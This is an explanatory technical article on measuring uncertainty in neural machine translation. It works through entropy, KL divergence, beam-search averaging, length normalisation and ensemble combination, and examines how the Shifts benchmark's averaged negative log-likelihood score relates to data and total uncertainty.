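# Data uncertainty and total uncertainty: what averaged negative log-likelihood measures in single models and ensembles

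## Background: sentence probabilities, ensembles and kinds of uncertainty

A machine translation model gives a probability to every translation it could produce, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how uncertain the model is about a given sentence. One simple score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to a handful of its own candidate translations. Computing this score doesn't require a correct translation. A high score means that the model gave little probability even to its own candidates, which may mean that the sentence is unlike the training data.

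Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) computed this score for English-to-Russian translation, with five candidates per sentence, in *Shifts*, a benchmark for models that have to handle data unlike their training data. When the probabilities come from one model, they call the score a measure of data uncertainty (also known as aleatoric uncertainty), which is roughly the ambiguity of the task itself. When the probabilities come from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, they call it a measure of total uncertainty, which also includes the models' lack of knowledge. For the theory, they cite Malinin and Gales (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*.

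The same formula can measure different quantities in a single model and an ensemble because they supply it with different probabilities. A single model's probabilities spread out when it rates several translations as plausible. An ensemble's averaged probabilities spread out in that case too, but they also spread out when each model strongly favours one translation and the models favour different ones. So only an ensemble's score can reflect disagreement between models. Some probability and information theory is needed to ask precisely whether the labels "data uncertainty" and "total uncertainty" are accurate.

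### How a translation gets its probability

Translation models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model writes its output one token at a time, from left to right. At each step it takes the source sentence and the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps. For an output y of three tokens and a source sentence x:

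P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x)

The last token is an end marker, so the model also has to give a probability to stopping where it does.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a made-up model whose vocabulary contains only "ok", "yes" and the end marker. The model gives "ok" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, a second "ok" a probability of 0.7, and the end marker after "ok ok" a probability of 1.0. The output "ok ok" therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.28.

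This is the most probable output, but a program that always picks the most likely next token doesn't find it. The program starts with "yes", which has probability 0.5, and then picks another "yes" at 0.4, so its output has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.20. Checking every possible output would find the most probable one, but with a realistic vocabulary of 40,000 tokens there are about 10⁹² different outputs of twenty tokens.

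Beam search is the usual compromise. At every step it keeps a fixed number of the most probable outputs, called the beam width, and drops the rest. With a width of two, the search in the toy example starts with "yes" (0.5) and "ok" (0.4), then extends both by every possible token. The extensions of "yes" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and those of "ok" have 0.28, 0.08 and 0.04. The search keeps the two most probable, "ok ok" (0.28) and "yes yes" (0.20). Both then end, so these are its final outputs. Translation systems generally use widths between 5 and 10, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

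Beam search is not guaranteed to find a model's most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, compared it with an exact search on a translation model and found that even a beam of 100 missed the most probable output for most sentences. Missing it often helped, because for more than half of the sentences the most probable output was an empty translation. The beam also covers only a small part of the model's total probability. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a beam of five covered 14.6% of it for an English-to-French model, and a beam of 200 covered only 22.4%. An average over the beam is therefore an average over a few unusually probable outputs, and any claim about the model's overall uncertainty has to allow for that.

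The outputs in the beam are usually called "hypotheses", but in learning theory a hypothesis is a candidate model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the word for a function that maps inputs to outcomes, and describes learning as finding a good one. A reader with that background could easily take an average "across five hypotheses" for an average across five models, when Malinin and colleagues had five hypotheses per sentence and three models. From here on, a hypothesis is always a candidate output, and the models in an ensemble are called its members.

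### Negative log-likelihood, entropy and divergence

Russian sometimes requires a choice that English does not. "I was tired" is *ya ustal* if the speaker is a man and *ya ustala* if the speaker is a woman. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the masculine version and 0.1 to the feminine one.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an output is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, the masculine version has an NLL of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the feminine version has an NLL of −ln 0.1 = 2.303. An output with probability 1 has an NLL of zero, and the NLL grows without limit as the probability shrinks toward zero. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The NLL of "ok ok" is 0.916 + 0.357 + 0 = 1.273, which equals −ln 0.28.

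Entropy is the expected NLL of an output drawn from the model's own distribution. Each output's NLL counts in proportion to that output's probability:

H(Q) = −Σ Q(y) ln Q(y)

For the model above, this is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. An even split would give 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes, and complete certainty would give zero.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why this quantity counts as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities and then receives a penalty equal to the NLL of the outcome. The forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by announcing their actual beliefs, and the expected penalty is then the entropy of those beliefs. This expectation is calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs, so it doesn't test whether they match reality.

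Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can make that check. It measures how far a distribution Q departs from another distribution P, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio with the weights of P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

If half of the people who say "I was tired" are women, then P is 0.5 for each version, and the divergence from P to the model's distribution Q is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. Swapping P and Q gives 0.368. Measures of disagreement within an ensemble differ in which direction they use. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

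When outputs come from P and a model Q scores them, the expected NLL is H(P) + KL(P‖Q). In the Russian example, the sum is 0.693 + 0.511 = 1.204. A model's NLL on correct translations, the reference NLL, therefore goes up when the model's probabilities are wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the same identity to estimate the entropy of text from language models' scores.

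The model's entropy is only 0.325 and includes no penalty for the error. The error even makes the model look better, because being too sure that speakers are men lowers its entropy. Malinin and colleagues computed their averaged NLL from the model's own hypotheses, so it is related to entropy and has the same limitation.

### How an ensemble is built

A random seed determines a neural network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples, so runs with different seeds produce different networks even on identical data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) use this variation to estimate uncertainty. They train several networks independently (they suggest five), each on all of the data, and average their predicted probabilities with equal weights. They also tried the older practice of training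 each network on its own random resample of the data, but performance got worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks tend to do better with more data.

The average can differ considerably from every member's prediction. If one member puts 0.9 on *ustal* and another puts 0.9 on *ustala*, the ensemble's prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.693. Each member's entropy is 0.325, and the excess comes entirely from their disagreement.

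Malinin and Gales give the procedure a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian treats the network's parameters as unknown quantities, starts with a prior distribution over their possible values, and updates it on the training data. The result is a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to the parameter values that remain plausible. The ideal prediction would average over all possible parameter values with the posterior as weights. Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so Malinin and Gales treat the M members as samples from an approximate posterior:

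P(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ P(y | x, θₘ)

Here D is the training data and θₘ is the parameters of member m. On this view, disagreement between members is a sign that the data did not determine how to translate a phrase, because if it had, all plausible parameter values would give about the same translation.

This picture is fairly loose, because the recipe reruns training with new seeds and never draws from a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. They explained that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and tries to identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may be the better choice when none of them is true. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes the narrower point that the disagreement in such an ensemble reflects random initialisation.

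According to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the same limit applies to later methods that reprocess the members' predictions after training. Members with the same architecture and training data can also share a gap or a mistake, and then they agree on a wrong prediction. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than the Bayesian interpretation implies.

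### Data, knowledge and total uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two examples to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatoric, because even the best model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would settle it. Malinin and Gales prefer the names data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty.

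In translation, data uncertainty comes from sentences with several good translations, such as "I was tired". Ott and colleagues note that a translator can also often choose between active and passive, or keep or drop a determiner, and may have to guess a tense or number that the source language leaves unmarked. Even a perfect model would spread its probability over these options. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) measures uncertainty by comparing different people's answers for the same sentence, and finds it much higher in translation than in grammar correction. Longer sentences are more uncertain in both tasks.

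Knowledge uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Take "the film was great, no cap", where "no cap" is slang for "no lie". Malinin and colleagues trained their models mainly on parliamentary and news text, in which a cap is more likely to be a hat or a limit on spending. The model lacks information that people who know the slang have, and more training data that use the slang would supply it. They used Reddit comments, which contain slang, acronyms and poor grammar, as shifted data, meaning data that differ from the training data in a known way. They used news text as in-domain data, which resemble the training data.

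Total uncertainty covers both sources. When this model translates "I was tired, no cap", its uncertainty comes from the speaker's gender, which no translator could tell from the sentence, and from the slang, which this model hasn't learned well. Both matter to a user deciding whether to trust the translation.

The boundary between data and knowledge uncertainty depends on the setup. If the input also states that the speaker is a woman, the uncertainty between *ustal* and *ustala* disappears, although more training sentences would never have removed it. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring additional features of the input can reduce aleatoric (data) uncertainty. *Position* (2025) distinguishes five sources of knowledge uncertainty, and rerunning the training with new seeds is unlikely to expose all five.

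A more serious problem for the single-model score is that a model's probabilities only estimate the ambiguity in the task, and the estimate can be poor where the model had little relevant training data. Given "no cap", a single model still outputs a distribution, which may be wide or narrow for reasons unrelated to how many good translations exist. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe as misleading the common idea that aleatoric uncertainty stays level on unfamiliar data while epistemic uncertainty rises. If the single-model score measured only the ambiguity of the task, it would flag Reddit comments only to the extent that they are more ambiguous than news. If epistemic uncertainty also affects the score, the score may detect shifted data better, but then "data uncertainty" is not quite the right name for it.

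## How the averaged score is computed

Scoring a sentence requires a set of outputs, a probability for each output, and a rule for averaging their NLLs. The outputs can be random draws or the contents of the beam, an ensemble can combine its members' probabilities in two ways, and the average can be plain or weighted. Some of these choices estimate the entropy of the predictive distribution (the probabilities that a model or ensemble gives to all possible outputs). Others give a different quantity, which can change which of two sentences counts as more uncertain.

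### Averaged NLL and reference NLL

In one study, Malinin and colleagues use negative log-likelihood (NLL) in three ways. They train their temperature forecasting models by minimizing the NLL of the measured temperatures. They use a corrected form of NLL as one measure of performance in a test on predicting how vehicles will move. In the translation test, they measure uncertainty by the NLL of the model's own candidate translations, which, unlike the other two uses, doesn't require the correct answer.

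The averaged NLL (the score on the model's own hypotheses) and the reference NLL (the score on the correct answer) can differ greatly for the same sentence. In the "I was tired" example, the reference NLL is 2.303 if the speaker is a woman and 0.105 if the speaker is a man. The averaged NLL is the same in both cases because its calculation doesn't use the speaker's gender.

Suppose a model translates "no cap" as a remark about headwear with a probability of 0.95 and gives the right translation a probability of 0.001. The NLL of its most probable hypothesis is 0.051, which suggests near certainty, while the reference NLL is 6.908. An average over the model's own hypotheses can reveal this confident mistake only if the model also spreads its probability across other hypotheses, which it may not do.

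The averaged NLL is useful because when a user types a sentence into a translation service, the service has no correct translation to compare its output with. Malinin and colleagues have this situation in mind when they describe a system that passes its most uncertain inputs to a human. They did pay translators at Yandex, the Russian technology company, to correct the spelling and grammar of the Reddit comments and then translate them into Russian. These reference translations are used to measure translation quality. Testing whether the score separates Reddit from news requires only the scores and a label for each sentence's source.

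A model also tends to give its own hypotheses a lower NLL than a human translation, since beam search looks for outputs with high probability. So an averaged NLL is not comparable with a reference NLL, even for the same model and sentence.

### Random samples and token entropies

Since entropy is an expected NLL, the obvious way to estimate it is to draw some outputs from the model. A program picks each token at random with the probability that the model gives it, and stops when it picks the end marker. Malinin and Gales start from this estimator. For S random outputs, and leaving aside for now a division by length that they also apply, it is

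H(P) ≈ −(1/S) Σ ln P(yₛ | x)

This unweighted average converges to the entropy as S grows, because each output is sampled in proportion to its probability. In the Russian example, about nine in ten draws are masculine, so the NLL of 0.105 enters the average about nine times as often as the NLL of 2.303, and with enough draws the average approaches 0.325.

The estimate is poor with few draws. When five draws from this model are all masculine, which happens 59% of the time, the estimate is 0.105. If one of the five is feminine, it is 0.545. Neither is close to the exact value of 0.325, and a real translation model has far more than two possible outputs.

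Malinin and Gales also give an estimator that uses the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each step instead of the NLL of the sampled token. It adds up these entropies along each sampled output and averages the totals over the samples. This works because, by the chain rule for entropy, the entropy of a whole output equals the expected sum of the entropies at its steps.

The toy model of Jurafsky and Martin is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose that every output ends after at most two words. The first step has probabilities of 0.5 for "yes", 0.4 for "ok" and 0.1 for ending at once, which gives an entropy of 0.943. After "yes" the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with an entropy of 1.089. After "ok" they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.802. The total is

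0.943 + 0.5 × 1.089 + 0.4 × 0.802 = 1.809

The seven possible outputs have probabilities of 0.28, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04, and computing the entropy directly from these also gives 1.809.

Token entropies usually make the estimate less noisy. If *ustal* and *ustala* are single tokens, the entropy at that step is 0.325 whichever the program draws, so one sample gives the exact answer. In longer outputs some noise remains, because the entropy at later steps depends on which tokens came before. However, the program needs the full distribution at each step, which a restricted interface may not provide.

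Both estimators apply to an ensemble in the same form. The program samples outputs from the ensemble's averaged distribution and uses the ensemble's probabilities throughout.

### Averaging over the beam

A translation system normally runs beam search, so it already has a few hypotheses and their probabilities, and reusing them takes almost no extra computation. Random sampling would draw more probable hypotheses more often, but beam search returns the same hypotheses every time, each of them once, regardless of probability. The average therefore has to give more weight to the more probable hypotheses.

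Malinin and Gales give each hypothesis y_b a weight π_b that depends on its probability and on a temperature T:

score = −Σ π_b ln P(y_b | x), where π_b = P(y_b | x)^(1/T) / Σ_k P(y_k | x)^(1/T)

The sums run over the hypotheses in the beam, and the weights add up to one. At a temperature of T = 1, each weight is proportional to the hypothesis's probability. A higher temperature makes the weights more equal, and a temperature close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the most probable hypothesis.

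At T = 1, the score converges to the entropy as the beam grows to include every possible output. At any other temperature, it generally converges to a different value, because the weights are wrong even when the beam includes every output. The same holds for the version of this estimator that uses token entropies along the hypotheses instead of their NLLs.

As T grows without limit, the exponent 1/T goes to zero, so each of the B hypotheses in the beam gets the weight 1/B and the score becomes the plain average of their NLLs. This average can rank sentences in the opposite order from the entropy.

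The Russian example shows the reversal with two hypotheses that cover all of the probability:

| Probabilities | Entropy (weighted average, T = 1) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.204 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The even split has higher entropy, as expected for the more uncertain case. The plain average instead ranks the model that strongly favours one version as more uncertain, because that model's unlikely second hypothesis has an NLL of 2.303 and gets half the weight.

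The figure of 1.204 also appeared earlier as the model's expected reference NLL when half of the speakers are women. The two values match because a plain average over hypotheses is the model's expected reference NLL if each hypothesis in the beam is equally likely to be the correct translation. It can be reasonable to want this value, but it describes a hypothetical case in which the model's ranking of its hypotheses carries no information.

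### What the beam's coverage adds

Real beams don't cover all of the probability. Let Z be the total probability of the hypotheses in the beam, and let π now be their probabilities divided by Z, so that they add up to one. These are the weights at T = 1. The probability of a hypothesis is then Z × π_b, and its NLL is −ln π_b − ln Z. Averaging with the weights π gives

weighted average = H(π) − ln Z

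The first term is the entropy within the beam. The second grows as the beam covers less. For the plain average, the same substitution leaves the mean of −ln π_b, which equals ln B plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to π:

plain average = ln B + KL(uniform‖π) − ln Z

Both scores contain the same coverage term, but they depend differently on how probability is spread across the hypotheses in the beam. H(π) is largest when the hypotheses are equally probable and falls to zero as the probability of one approaches 1. KL(uniform‖π) is zero when they are equally probable and grows without limit as one approaches 1. The plain average is never lower than the weighted one, and the two are equal only when all hypotheses in the beam have the same probability.

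For example, two beams of five hypotheses might both cover 0.9 of the probability. In the even beam, each hypothesis has a probability of 0.18. In the peaked beam, one has 0.86 and the other four have 0.01 each. The coverage term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for both.

For the even beam, H(π) and ln B are both ln 5 = 1.609, and the divergence is zero, so both averages are 1.715. For the peaked beam, H(π) is 0.243, so the weighted average is 0.349. The divergence is 2.000, so the plain average is 3.714. The peaked beam therefore appears much more certain than the even beam under the weighted average, but much less certain under the plain average.

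The temperature decides between these verdicts:

| Temperature | Even beam | Peaked beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.715 | 0.349 |
| 2 | 1.715 | 1.493 |
| 10 | 1.715 | 3.355 |
| No limit (plain average) | 1.715 | 3.714 |

The order reverses at a temperature T of about 2.2, so the choice of T matters, at least for beams as lopsided as this one.

Beam width also matters. Suppose that in both cases the remaining 0.1 of the probability belongs to ten more outputs at 0.01 each, so a beam of fifteen would cover every output. The entropy of the full distribution is then 2.004 in the case with the even beam and 0.774 in the case with the peaked beam.

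| Beam width | Even, weighted | Even, plain | Peaked, weighted | Peaked, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.715 | 1.715 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.715 | 1.715 | 0.349 | 3.714 |
| 15 | 2.004 | 3.642 | 0.774 | 4.308 |

The weighted averages equal the entropies once the beam covers every possible output. The plain averages are higher than the entropies, and widening the beam increases the gap, because each added hypothesis is improbable but counts as much as the best one. With thousands of outputs in the beam, a plain average would mostly reflect how improbable the bad translations are.

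A width of one gives a single hypothesis, so no weighting is needed and the score is the NLL of the model's best output. This score ranks the two cases correctly here, although both values are below the entropies.

How much of this applies to real translation depends on the probabilities in real beams. Ott and colleagues found that a beam of five had 14.6% coverage. At that coverage, −ln Z is 1.924, which is more than the maximum possible H(π) for five hypotheses. If the five probabilities were 0.060, 0.035, 0.022, 0.016 and 0.013, which add up to 0.146, the weighted average would be 3.37 and the plain average 3.69. The difference is modest, and most of each score comes from −ln Z, which measures how improbable the beam is as a whole.

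The two averages probably rank long sentences with many good translations similarly. The reversal is mainly a risk for short or simple sentences, where the model may give one translation most of the probability and fill the rest of its beam with poor alternatives. A news article and a Reddit thread contain different numbers of short, simple sentences, so the reversal could affect a comparison between them, in a direction that is hard to guess.

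Neither average over a small beam is a reliable estimate of the entropy. For the toy model's beam of two ("ok ok" at 0.28 and "yes yes" at 0.20), the weighted average is 1.413 and the plain average is 1.441, while the true entropy is 1.809. Summing the token entropies along each hypothesis and averaging the two sums with the same weights gives 1.865, which is much closer. A token entropy covers every option at a step, including those the search then drops, but not what would have followed the dropped options, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

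An inaccurate estimate can still be good enough for detecting shifted data. Detection depends only on whether shifted sentences tend to score higher than in-domain ones, so an error does harm only if it changes the order of the scores. A constant error, or one that grows with the entropy, leaves the order unchanged.

### Length normalisation

The NLL of an output is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a ten-token output has an NLL of 2.23 and a forty-token output has an NLL of 8.93, even though the longer output is no harder per token. A detector that used these totals would largely sort outputs by length.

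Length normalisation divides each hypothesis's NLL by its number of tokens before averaging. Both outputs in the example then score 0.223. In the beam formula, each term becomes

−π_b × (1/L_b) × ln P(y_b | x)

where L_b is the length of hypothesis b. If all hypotheses have the same length L, the identities from before still hold after dividing everything by L. If they don't, a short hypothesis can have a surprisingly large effect. An empty translation consists of the end marker alone. If its probability is 0.001, its NLL per token is 6.91, while a translation of 25 tokens with the same total probability has an NLL per token of only 0.28.

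Malinin and Gales normalise the NLL by output length. Whether this helps detect shifted data depends on how the model behaves on such data. For example, a model might give each token a probability of 0.8 in an in-domain output of 30 tokens, but only 0.6 in a shifted output of 10 tokens. The total NLLs are 6.69 and 5.11, so the in-domain sentence looks more uncertain only because its translation is longer. The per-token scores are 0.223 and 0.511, so the shifted sentence looks more uncertain after normalisation.

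Normalisation can't help if the model is more confident per token on the shifted input. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a shifted output of 70 tokens has a total NLL of 7.38, which is above the in-domain 6.69 only because the output is longer. Its score per token is 0.105, well below the in-domain 0.223, so a detector that uses normalised scores would rate the shifted sentence as safer.

Totals can also be useful. A long sentence has more possible translations than a short one, and the entropy of the whole output reflects this difference, which dividing by length removes. A user who wants to know whether a translation contains any errors may care about the total, because forty tokens offer more chances for error than ten. For comparing two collections of text that differ in sentence length, the score per token seems better, since totals could distinguish the collections by length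 alone.

Length normalisation also changes what the estimators converge to. Take a model that stops at once with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise writes one fixed word and then stops. Its entropy is 0.325, and without normalisation both the sampled NLLs and the sampled token entropies converge to that value. With normalisation, the average NLL converges to

0.9 × (0.105 / 2) + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.278

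and the average token entropy converges to

0.9 × (0.325 / 2) + 0.1 × 0.325 = 0.179

The two values differ because the improbable output is also the shorter one, and dividing by length gives it extra influence. The gap should be far smaller in ordinary translation, where the lengths of plausible outputs differ by only a few tokens. The chain rule guarantees agreement only for the totals, so a per-token score is related to the entropy but is only loosely an estimate of it.

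### Combining the members of an ensemble

So far the probability P(y | x) could come from one model or from an ensemble. For an ensemble there are two ways to compute it. Averaging per sentence means that each of the M members first computes the probability of the whole output, and the ensemble then takes the mean:

P(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ Πₗ P(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁, x, θₘ)

Averaging per token means taking the mean of the members' probabilities at every step and then multiplying these means:

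P(y | x) = Πₗ (1/M) Σₘ P(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁, x, θₘ)

Here Π stands for a product over the tokens. Both formulas give proper distributions, whose probabilities add up to one, but the distributions differ.

Suppose that two members translate "Hello, how are you?" into Russian. An informal speaker would say *Privet, kak ty?* and a formal one *Zdravstvuyte, kak vy?* The first member gives the informal greeting and the informal pronoun a probability of 0.9 each. The second member gives the formal greeting and the formal pronoun 0.9 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, each member's probabilities for the pronoun don't depend on the greeting.

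If the ensemble averages per token, each option gets 0.5 at both steps, so all four combinations have a probability of 0.25. If it averages per sentence, *Privet, kak ty?* and the fully formal version each get (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, while the two odd mixtures, such as *Privet, kak vy?*, each get (0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09. The entropy is 1.386 with per-token averaging and 1.165 with per-sentence averaging.

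The results differ because averaging per sentence in effect reweights the members after each token. After *Privet*, the member that gave it a high probability has a weight of 0.9 for the next token, and the other has 0.1. The probability of *ty* is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the 0.41 from before. Averaging per token uses equal weights at every step, regardless of the probabilities the members gave the earlier tokens.

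Taken literally, the Bayesian formula for an ensemble prescribes averaging per sentence. It treats each member as a complete account of how to translate, assumes that one member is right, and uses the tokens so far as evidence about which one. In the example, averaging per sentence makes mixtures of formal and informal speech improbable, which is sensible.

Malinin and Gales found that, on translation, averaging the ensemble's probabilities per token did slightly better than averaging them over whole sequences. It gave higher BLEU, a standard score for how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference translation, and lower NLL on the reference translations. They also note that Fairseq, a widely used toolkit for training translation models, averages per token.

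One likely explanation is that different members are good at predicting different parts of a sentence. Suppose the correct answer in the example were one of the mixtures. Neither member gives it a probability above 0.09, so averaging per sentence can't either, while averaging per token gives it 0.25. In general, the mean of M sentence probabilities lies between the best member's probability divided by M and the best member's probability. So with averaging per sentence, the ensemble's NLL for an output lies between the best member's NLL and that value plus ln M.

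For three members, ln M is 1.099. With averaging per sentence, the length-normalised score of a 25-token output therefore stays within 0.044 of the NLL per token of the member that gives the output the highest probability, however low the other members' probabilities are.

Averaging per token has no such ceiling. In a 25-choice version of the two-member example, one member gives an option probability 0.9 at every choice and the other gives the same option 0.1. The output made of these options has an NLL of 2.63 under the best member, or 0.105 per token. Averaging per sentence raises this to 3.33, or 0.133 per token, while averaging per token raises it to 17.33, or 0.693 per token. Real members don't disagree this persistently, but disagreement throughout a long sentence raises a length-normalised score much more with per-token averaging than with per-sentence averaging.

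Mutual information, the standard way to isolate disagreement between ensemble members, is the entropy of the members' averaged distribution minus the average of their entropies. When applied to whole outputs, it assumes that the ensemble's distribution is the average of the members' distributions over whole outputs, which is true only when the ensemble averages per sentence.

### Which version the Shifts test used

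Malinin and colleagues describe their translation score as the negative log-likelihood averaged across all five hypotheses. In the main text, they don't specify the weights, whether they divided by length, or how they combined the three members' probabilities for the score. Read literally, their description means a plain average, but they cite Malinin and Gales, who use a weighted average over the beam.

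They do describe weights for one of their quality measures, expected GLEU (eGLEU), which compares each hypothesis with the reference and averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by a confidence. They describe computing these confidences by exponentiating the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each hypothesis and normalising over the beam. Taken literally, this gives the least probable hypotheses the highest confidence, since exponentiating the NLL gives one divided by the probability. In the peaked beam from before, the hypothesis with a probability of 0.86 would get a weight of 0.3%. They almost certainly meant the log-likelihood without the minus sign, which gives the weights for T = 1. Their description does not link these weights to the uncertainty score.

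The public documentation doesn't settle how the averaged score is computed. The front page of the code repository, *Shifts Challege*, covers the data, licences and downloads but gives no formula for the score. Yandex Research's *Machine Translation*, the page for the translation track of the competition that accompanied the benchmark, requires non-negative confidences that sum to one, but applies them only to eGLEU. It prescribes no uncertainty score, which makes sense because finding a better one was part of the task.

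Malinin and colleagues trained their models with a modified copy of Fairseq. Fairseq averages an ensemble's predictions at each token, so their ensemble's five hypotheses and the probabilities of those hypotheses probably came from per-token averaging. If so, the ensemble's score could reflect disagreement between its models throughout a sentence, but its distribution over whole translations would not be exactly the Bayesian average that "total uncertainty" refers to.

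## What the score measures for a single model

A single model's averaged NLL approaches the entropy of that model's predictive distribution when it is computed with random samples, or with weights at T = 1 and a wide enough beam (leaving length normalisation aside). Data uncertainty is the entropy of the distribution that correct translations of the sentence actually follow. The two entropies are only guaranteed to match if the model's probabilities are correct, so how well the score measures data uncertainty depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

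### The model's entropy and the true entropy

Suppose that 70% of the people who say "I was tired" in some kind of text are men. A translator who sees only the sentence should then give *ustal* a probability of 0.7 and *ustala* 0.3. This is the true distribution P, and its entropy of 0.611 is the sentence's data uncertainty. The identity given earlier for the expected reference NLL of a model with distribution Q follows from splitting ln Q(y) into ln P(y) minus the logarithm of P(y) / Q(y):

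−Σ P(y) ln Q(y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y) + Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the data uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the model. KL(P‖Q) is the cost of the model's errors and is never negative. The model's own entropy, H(Q), doesn't appear anywhere in this identity, and it can be too low, too high or accidentally right:

| Model's probabilities | Model's entropy | Expected reference NLL | KL(P‖Q) |
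|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (correct) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.935 | 0.324 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.339 |

The overconfident model's score is less than a third of the true data uncertainty, and its expected NLL on correct translations is almost five times its score. The model in the last row has its probabilities reversed, but its entropy is still correct.

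The even split shows a limit of comparing a model's entropy with its reference NLL, a common check. The two agree here even though the model is wrong and overstates the data uncertainty.

Bickford Smith and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, under certain assumptions, the entropy of a model's prediction is the model's best estimate of its own expected reference NLL. The model's best estimate of the data uncertainty is the average entropy over the parameter values that are plausible under the model. A single trained network has only one set of parameter values, so the two estimates are equal. But the quantities they estimate differ by KL(P‖Q), so using one number for both assumes that the model has no error. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that neither estimate is guaranteed to be accurate.

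### What training does on familiar sentences

Translation models normally learn by minimizing the NLL of the reference translations in the training data. With unlimited data, the identity turns this training loss into

Σ p(x) [H(P(· | x)) + KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x))]

where the sum runs over source sentences x and p(x) is how often each one occurs. Training can't change the entropy term, so the only way to lower the loss is to reduce the divergence. This pushes an overconfident model to spread its probability out and an underconfident one to concentrate it.

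Real training data usually contain a sentence only once, with one translation, so a model has to use similar sentences to learn how to spread probability across possible translations. Ott and colleagues found a rare exception in their English-French data, where "The President cut off the speaker" occurs almost 800 times with 36 different translations. The model's probabilities for these translations match their frequencies rather well.

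They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the data uncertainty. They chose ten words in the target language, replaced each occurrence with one of two new words at a fixed rate, and trained a new model on the result. When they sampled translations at random, the two new words appeared at close to their rates in the training data, for every rate they tried, but beam search used the more common word too often.

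A score computed from a small beam can understate the uncertainty even when the model's probabilities are right. If a choice has two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and every hypothesis in the beam contains the more likely one, the choice contributes −ln 0.7 = 0.357 to the score instead of its full entropy of 0.611.

### Copied sentences in the training data

Training pulls a model toward the distribution in its training data, including any mistakes there. Ott and colleagues call uncertainty from the ambiguity of translation intrinsic, and uncertainty from flawed data extrinsic. Text collected from the web may pair a sentence with a partial translation, a translation that adds information, or an untranslated copy of itself. They found that such copies made up 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets.

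Even a model that fits such data perfectly has the wrong entropy for the task. If 2% of the references for "I was tired" are English copies and the rest follow the 70/30 split, the entropy is

0.098 + 0.98 × 0.611 = 0.697

where 0.098 is the entropy of the choice between copying and translating. Cleaner data would bring it back to 0.611. For a long sentence with many translations, the same 2% would make little relative difference.

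Copies have a larger effect on beam search. The English-French model gives the first word of a copy a low probability, but after about three copied words it is almost certain to continue copying. A wider beam is more likely to keep the improbable first word, and the copy then beats the real translations, whose probability drops a little at every choice of wording. Copies made up 2.6% of the outputs at a beam width of 1 and 3.5% at a width of 20. In a test with artificially added copies, replacing just 1% of the training translations cost 3.3 BLEU points at a width of 20. (Confident copying can also hide unfamiliar input from an uncertainty score.)

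### Too much spread over whole sentences

Copies explain only part of the mismatch that Ott and colleagues found. They drew 10,000 random translations per sentence from their English-French model, and these covered only 24.9% of the probability the model assigns to all translations. Human translators also vary a lot, so this spread doesn't prove that the model is wrong. To test the model, the researchers compared it with human translations in several ways.

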